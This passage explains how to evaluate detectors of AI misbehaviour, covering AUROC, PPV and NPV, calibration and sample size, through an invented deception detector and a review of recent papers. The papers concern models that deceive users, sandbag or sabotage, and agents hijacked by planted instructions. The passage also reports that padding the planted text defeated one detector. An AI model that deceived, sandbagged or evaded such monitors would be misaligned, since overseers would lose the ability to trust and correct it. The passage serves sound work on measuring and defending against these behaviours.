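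When a miss is only nine times as bad as a false alarm, the lenient monitor is worse than having no monitor. When a miss is 99 times as bad, its advantage over the strict monitor is equivalent to catching 1,100 more cases per million with no extra false alarms. The two monitors are equally good when a miss is about 63 times as bad. F1 and MCC would have favoured the strict monitor at all three ratios.

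At a cost of 999, a company would do better to review everything than to use the strict monitor, because the monitor's NPV is too low. Clearing an example makes sense only if the chance that it is positive, 1 − NPV, is less than p. The strict monitor's NPV is 99.64%, so an example it clears has a 0.36% chance of being positive, well above this company's threshold of 0.1%. For the lenient monitor, the chance is 0.06%. Comparing a monitor's net benefit with that of flagging everything therefore shows whether its NPV is high enough, although net benefit doesn't report NPV itself.

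A decision curve plots net benefit against p, with lines for flagging everything and flagging nothing. The user looks only at the range of p she considers reasonable. If one detector has the highest net benefit across that range, she can choose it without settling on an exact p. If the curves cross within the range, as they do for these two monitors between 1% and 10%, she has to narrow the range.

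Cost-based measures require someone to name a range of costs, which Hand notes is typically very hard, even in finance. It is harder still when a miss might mean a successful sabotage attempt that nobody has ever seen. The calculation also needs a base rate, and it relies on the TPR and FPR staying the same in deployment.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Decision curves usually treat a detector's score as a probability, so a user with a p of 1% can flag every example scoring above 0.01. This works only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the examples scoring 0.9 are positive, about 1% of those scoring 0.01 are, and so on.

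AUROC can't show this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If we divided all nine of the probe's scores by ten, its AUROC would still be 0.80, but the answer it had scored at 0.9 would appear to have a 9% chance of being deceptive.

The Brier score does respond to such a change. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative:

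Brier score = average of (score − truth)²

A lower Brier score is better. The nine-answer probe scores 0.18, and dividing its outputs by ten raises this to 0.39. A detector that ignored the answers and gave each one the base rate of 4/9 would score 0.25, which is better than the rescaled probe.

This baseline is b(1 − b), so it shrinks as the behaviour becomes rarer. At a base rate of 0.1%, a detector that ignores its input gets a Brier score of about 0.001, which looks excellent. The score also mixes calibration with the ability to separate the classes, so evaluators often plot the share of positives against the predicted probability to check calibration on its own.

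A calibrated probe stops being calibrated when the base rate changes. If a probe is calibrated on a balanced test set, a score of 0.9 means the odds that an example is positive are 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3%. The developer can correct the scores with the same odds calculation that converts NPV, provided that she knows the new base rate and the positives and negatives otherwise resemble those in the test set.

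Well-calibrated scores would be more useful to an auditor than a single NPV, because each cleared answer would have its own probability of being deceptive. NPV would be 1 minus the average of those probabilities. The nine-answer probe clears answers scoring 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which would imply an NPV of 0.80, compared with the measured 0.67. Three answers are far too few to show whether the scores are miscalibrated. Checking that answers scoring 0.001 are deceptive one time in a thousand would take many thousands of labelled answers with scores that low, since 5,000 would contain only about five deceptive ones.

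## A detector evaluation worked through from data to report

The detector in this example is invented. Its developer wants to know how well it recognises transcripts in which a language model deceives the user. She collects 400 honest transcripts and 40 deceptive ones, which she produces by instructing a model to lie. Each transcript comes from a different scenario, so she treats all 440 as independent. Before scoring any of them, she uses other data to set the detector's threshold, aiming for an FPR of 1%.

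The detector's AUROC is 0.95. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.024, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.90 to just under 1. At her threshold, the results are:

| | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts (TPR) | 26 of 40 | 65% | 50% to 78% |
| Honest transcripts (FPR) | 4 of 400 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.5% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better than symmetric ones when a rate is close to zero. An interval of two standard errors either side of the 1% FPR would start at 0.005%, which is far too low for a detector that raised four false alarms.

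A reader could not have worked out the TPR from the AUROC alone. With an AUROC of 0.95, the TPR at an FPR of 1% could be as low as 0%. It would be 50% if the scores for positives and negatives followed normal distributions with equal variance.

### From rates to verdicts

The developer can now calculate what the detector's verdicts would mean in two settings. In the first, a company screens ordinary traffic, and one transcript in a thousand is deceptive. In the second, an auditor examines transcripts from a suspect model and thinks half of them are deceptive.

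| Per million transcripts | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts caught | 650 | 325,000 |
| Deceptive transcripts missed | 350 | 175,000 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 5,000 |
| PPV | 6% | 98.5% |
| NPV | 99.96% | 74% |
| NPV from clearing everything | 99.9% | 50% |

For the company, 94% of flags are false alarms, and the NPV is high mainly because deception is rare. A flag gives the auditor strong evidence of deception, but about a quarter of the transcripts the detector doesn't flag are also deceptive.

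All of these figures inherit the uncertainty in TPR and FPR. Combining the least favourable ends of the two intervals, and then the most favourable ends, gives these ranges:

| | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| PPV at a base rate of 0.1% | 6% | 2% to 17% |
| NPV at a base rate of 0.1% | 99.96% | 99.95% to 99.98% |
| PPV at a base rate of 50% | 98.5% | 95% to 99.5% |
| NPV at a base rate of 50% | 74% | 66% to 82% |

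The ranges are somewhat too wide, because both rates are unlikely to be at their worst together. A direct 95% interval for the ratio of TPR to FPR narrows the first range to between 2.3% and 15%. Even so, the company's reviewers might read anywhere from 7 to more than 40 transcripts for each deceptive one they find.

Most of the uncertainty in the company's PPV comes from estimating the FPR from four false alarms. Varying only the FPR moves the PPV between 2.5% and 14%, while varying only the TPR moves it between 4.7% and 7.2%. The auditor's NPV ranges from 66% to 82% as the TPR varies, but changes by less than half a percentage point as the FPR varies. The developer should therefore collect additional honest transcripts if she is building a filter for ordinary traffic, and additional deceptive ones if she wants to help auditors clear transcripts.

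### Matching the measure to the use

AUROC is suitable for comparing detectors in research, provided that the developer reports an interval for the difference in AUROC. Suppose an older detector has an AUROC of 0.92 on the same 440 transcripts, and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.7. The standard error of the 0.03 difference is then about 0.022, so its interval runs from −0.01 to 0.07, and she can't yet claim that the new detector ranks transcripts better. With four times as many transcripts of each kind, the same difference would be 2.8 standard errors, which would be enough to support that claim.

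To flag transcripts for review, she needs the TPR at an FPR the reviewers can handle, along with the PPV. If the company screens a million transcripts a day but can review only 1,000 false alarms, it needs an FPR of 0.1%, and the TPR of 65% would no longer apply at that rate.

To clear a transcript or a model, an auditor needs the miss rate with an upper bound, the negative likelihood ratio, and the NPV over a range of base rates. The miss rate here is 35% but could be about 50%, so the negative likelihood ratio is 0.35 but could be 0.51.

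| Base rate | NPV | NPV if the miss rate is 50% | NPV from clearing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99% |
| 10% | 96% | 95% | 90% |
| 30% | 87% | 82% | 70% |
| 50% | 74% | 66% | 50% |

A lower threshold would suit the auditor better. Suppose the developer had also fixed one in advance that flagged all 40 deceptive transcripts and 80 of the honest ones. By the exact form of the rule of three, the miss rate could be as high as 7.2%, but at a base rate of 30% the NPV would be at least 96%. The developer must choose this threshold before seeing the test scores, because a threshold placed just below the lowest-scoring deceptive transcript would catch all 40 however poor the detector was.

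These figures apply to single transcripts. To clear a whole model, the auditor would need rates measured on whole models.

### Working backwards to a sample size

The developer could have planned her test set by deciding how precise each figure had to be. For a rate near p with a margin of d on either side, the number of examples is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

To measure a TPR near 65% to within five percentage points, she needs about 350 deceptive transcripts, almost nine times as many as she has.

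She needs about 10,000 honest transcripts to expect ten false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%. If she saw exactly ten, the 95% interval for the FPR would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%, or between 500 and 1,800 false alarms a day for the company. Her 400 honest transcripts are too few to show whether the FPR is as low as 0.1%. A detector with that FPR would have about a 67% chance of flagging none of them, but a detector with an FPR of 0.3% would still have a 30% chance.

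Planning the sample size around AUROC alone would not have revealed this problem. *powerROC* (2025) describes a web tool that takes the expected AUROC, the base rate in the test population and the desired interval width, then increases the sample size until the interval is narrow enough. The paper recommends a width of 0.1 or less. The invented evaluation meets that standard, with an AUROC interval 0.095 wide, but its TPR interval spans 28 percentage points.

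The requirements for clearing a model depend on how strong a claim the auditor wants to make. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector adds some evidence to a wider audit, and a moderate signal is enough for that. The strong hope is that it can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with a probability of at least 95%".

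Suppose the auditor starts with a prior of 50%, and the detector has an FPR of 1%. A 95% NPV then requires a miss rate of at most 5.2%. To show this with 95% confidence, the detector would have to catch 56 out of 56 independent positives, or miss at most two of about 120. The developer's detector missed 14 of 40, so more data would only confirm that it isn't good enough at this threshold.

### When the examples don't exist

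Perhaps nobody has 350 independent examples of the deception that matters, and whole models with known hidden behaviour are even scarcer. In that case, an evaluator can publish her raw counts so that readers can see how little evidence there is and calculate their own intervals.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) audits models for sandbagging with a person-fit score, which measures how unusual a pattern of right and wrong answers is for a model of that overall ability. It sets the threshold so that 10% of 171 genuine models would be flagged. Under three framings of the instruction, the audit caught 10 of 11, 10 of 10 and 8 of 10 runs with what the paper calls targeted sandbagging, and 2 of 11, 2 of 10 and 7 of 10 runs with uniform sandbagging.

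The counts show how uncertain each percentage is. The interval for 10 of 11 is about 62% to 98%, and even after catching 10 of 10, the method could be missing up to 26% of cases. The counts also show that the method is weaker on uniform sandbagging, which an average over all runs would partly hide.

An evaluator should also leave out figures that her data can't support. The invented developer should not report a TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, since one false alarm among 400 transcripts already gives an FPR of 0.25%. She can report the TPR at an FPR of 1% and say that she has not tested the threshold the company needs. For any claim about NPV, she can add the lowest TPR at which the claim would still hold.

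In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, some benign models improved about as much after fine-tuning as the sandbagging ones, so the improvement was a poor way to tell them apart. But fine-tuning can bring out ability that a model had not shown, whether or not the model was concealing it. The paper therefore suggests that developers may do better to concentrate on eliciting full performance than on detecting sandbagging, although it still calls for better detectors as evidence of whether sandbagging happens.

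### What recent papers report

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, studied how the type of lie in a probe's training data affects what the probe can detect. They trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of deception. They mainly report AUROC, along with recall (TPR) at a score threshold of 0.5. They acknowledge that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on FPR, but leave such thresholds to future work because they are studying how models represent deception.

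This is a good reason to prefer AUROC. Whether a deep layer separates lies from honest answers better than a shallow one is a question about ranking, and the answer doesn't depend on reviewers' workload. When models falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, which means they tended to score the lies below the honest answers. Recall couldn't have shown this. It was about 0.01 for these probes, which could have meant only that the threshold was too high.

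The recall figures are harder to defend because they appear without FPRs. One probe had an AUROC of 0.62 and a recall of 0.00 on one dataset. On another dataset, at a deeper layer, the same type of probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a recall of 0.90. The second probe ranked answers worse than chance, so it presumably caught 90% of the lies by flagging most of the honest answers too. A study of representations could omit recall at the 0.5 threshold without losing much information.

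The evaluation does need confidence intervals, however. Moustafa and colleagues say they omitted significance tests because their claims are deliberately cautious. Yet they also say that one probe gives the clearest gains among the more structured designs, particularly on one dataset. On that dataset, the probe's AUROC was 0.41 at one layer and 0.61 at the other, compared with 0.40 and 0.56 for ordinary logistic regression. With 100 examples in each class, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so differences this small need a paired interval whether or not anyone plans to deploy the probe.

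Hallucination research also relies heavily on AUROC. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, uses it as the primary measure. The benchmark also compares the methods' running times, but not the harm their errors cause. Mittal and Mittal also relied on AUROC, but gave an interval for each value.

*PARALLAX* (2026) checks every hallucination AUROC above 0.85 in three ways. It calculates a bootstrap interval, repeats the evaluation with shuffled labels, and compares the method with a baseline that reads only the text. A result counts as validated if the lower end of its interval is above 0.80 and the method beats the text baseline by more than 0.05. Only three results passed. The baseline is useful because it can show that the text alone is enough to score well on a benchmark, which a narrow interval can't. A paired interval for the gap between the method and the baseline would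 be a better test than a fixed margin of 0.05, because a gap of that size could be noise on a small test set.

In lie detection, Cooney and colleagues show why a threshold is worth reporting alongside AUROC. They tested two activation probes on models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour and deny it. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of a model's answers to ordinary instructions. Both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75, but median balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and one minus FPR, was 0.65 for one and 0.52 for the other. At 0.52, the TPR is only about four percentage points higher than the FPR, so the second probe's threshold was badly placed even though its scores carried information.

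Cooney and colleagues also found a mistake in how a published detector's threshold was set. A 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that a deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at an FPR of 1%. The released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens (pieces of words), although the probe judged each answer by its average score. Correcting this lowered the TPR on one test set from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC would not have changed, since the mistake affected only the threshold. Publishing the FPR measured on separate honest answers makes such mistakes easier to notice.

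Balanced accuracy doesn't determine NPV either. On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models tested, the best single-layer detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies. At a prior of 50%, its NPV would be 85% if the FPR were 1% and the TPR 83%, or 91% if the two error rates were equal. Both are below 95%, which fits the paper's conclusion that the strong hope is out of reach for now.

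Hollinsworth and colleagues report both AUROC and recall at an FPR of 1% for their sabotage probes, and the probes' advantage over monitors looks much larger in recall. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe's AUROC was only 0.010 higher than the best monitor's. But at an FPR of 1%, one of their probes on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. They set each threshold using the test negatives, so the FPR in use could be higher than 1%, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments.

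The most complete example is *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026), which studies agents that attackers have hijacked by planting instructions in the material the agents read. It first audits eleven earlier evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Only four reported a threshold-free measure, so this field tends to have the opposite gap from lie detection.

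They then tested their own detectors with thresholds fixed on training data. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its PPV would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack caught. They also report its recall (77.1%) and FPR (19.2%), from which a reader can calculate an NPV of 99.4% at the same attack rate. Clearing every session would give an NPV of 98%.

The PPV depended on which negatives were used. It would be 11.7% if they were all ordinary sessions and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives, meaning harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Stating the base rate is therefore not enough to make a PPV meaningful. The hypothetical developer, who tested only one kind of honest transcript, should expect her FPR to rise on transcripts that discuss deception or contain fiction.

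Abbasi and colleagues also included a simple classifier that reads the full text. Its AUROC was 0.999 on the benchmark it trained on and 0.520 on a second benchmark. The first score came largely from recognising the templates behind the synthetic data. The classifier flagged none of the first benchmark's 825 negatives, so its measured PPV was 100%, which they sensibly report with a lower bound of 77.1%.

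Some of the detectors relied on cues that an attacker controls. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text reduced the first detector's recall from 77.1% to 3.3%, well below its FPR, so a session it cleared would have been more likely than average to be an attack. The researchers did not check whether the longer attacks would still work on the agents.

| Study | Uncertainty | Operating point | Base rate in use |
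|---|---|---|---|
| Moustafa and colleagues | No intervals in the results tables | Recall at a score of 0.5, without FPR | None |
| Mittal and Mittal | Bootstrap interval for each AUROC | None | None |
| Cooney and colleagues | Standard errors across models | Threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers | None |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Bootstrap over whole episodes | Recall at 1% FPR, set on the test data | None |
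| Abbasi and colleagues | Bootstrap intervals, paired for comparisons | Threshold fixed on training data | 1% to 10% |

### The finished report

Abbasi and colleagues end with seven recommendations, which include stating attack rates, reporting the FPR for each kind of negative, using a text baseline and fixing thresholds without test data. None covers NPV, so an auditor has to add it. The next table combines their recommendations with the measures for clearing transcripts and fills in each item for the invented detector.

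| Item | Entry for the invented detector |
|---|---|
| Examples in each class, and how many are independent | 40 deceptive and 400 honest, each from a different scenario |
| Kinds of positive and negative | Lies on instruction; no hard negatives tested |
| AUROC with its interval | 0.95 (0.90 to just under 1) |
| Difference from a rival on the same examples | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| How the threshold was chosen | Fixed beforehand on other data, for an FPR of 1% |
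| TPR with counts and interval | 26 of 40, 65% (50% to 78%) |
| FPR with counts and interval | 4 of 400, 1% (0.4% to 2.5%) |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.35, or 0.51 if the miss rate is 50% |
| PPV at stated base rates | 6% at 0.1%; 98.5% at 50% |
| NPV, beside the NPV from clearing everything | 99.96% against 99.9% at a base rate of 0.1%; 74% against 50% at 50% |
| Misses and false alarms per million | 350 and 9,990 at a base rate of 0.1% |
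| Text-only baseline | Not tested |
| What the data can't show | TPR at an FPR of 0.1%; performance on lies the model tells unprompted |
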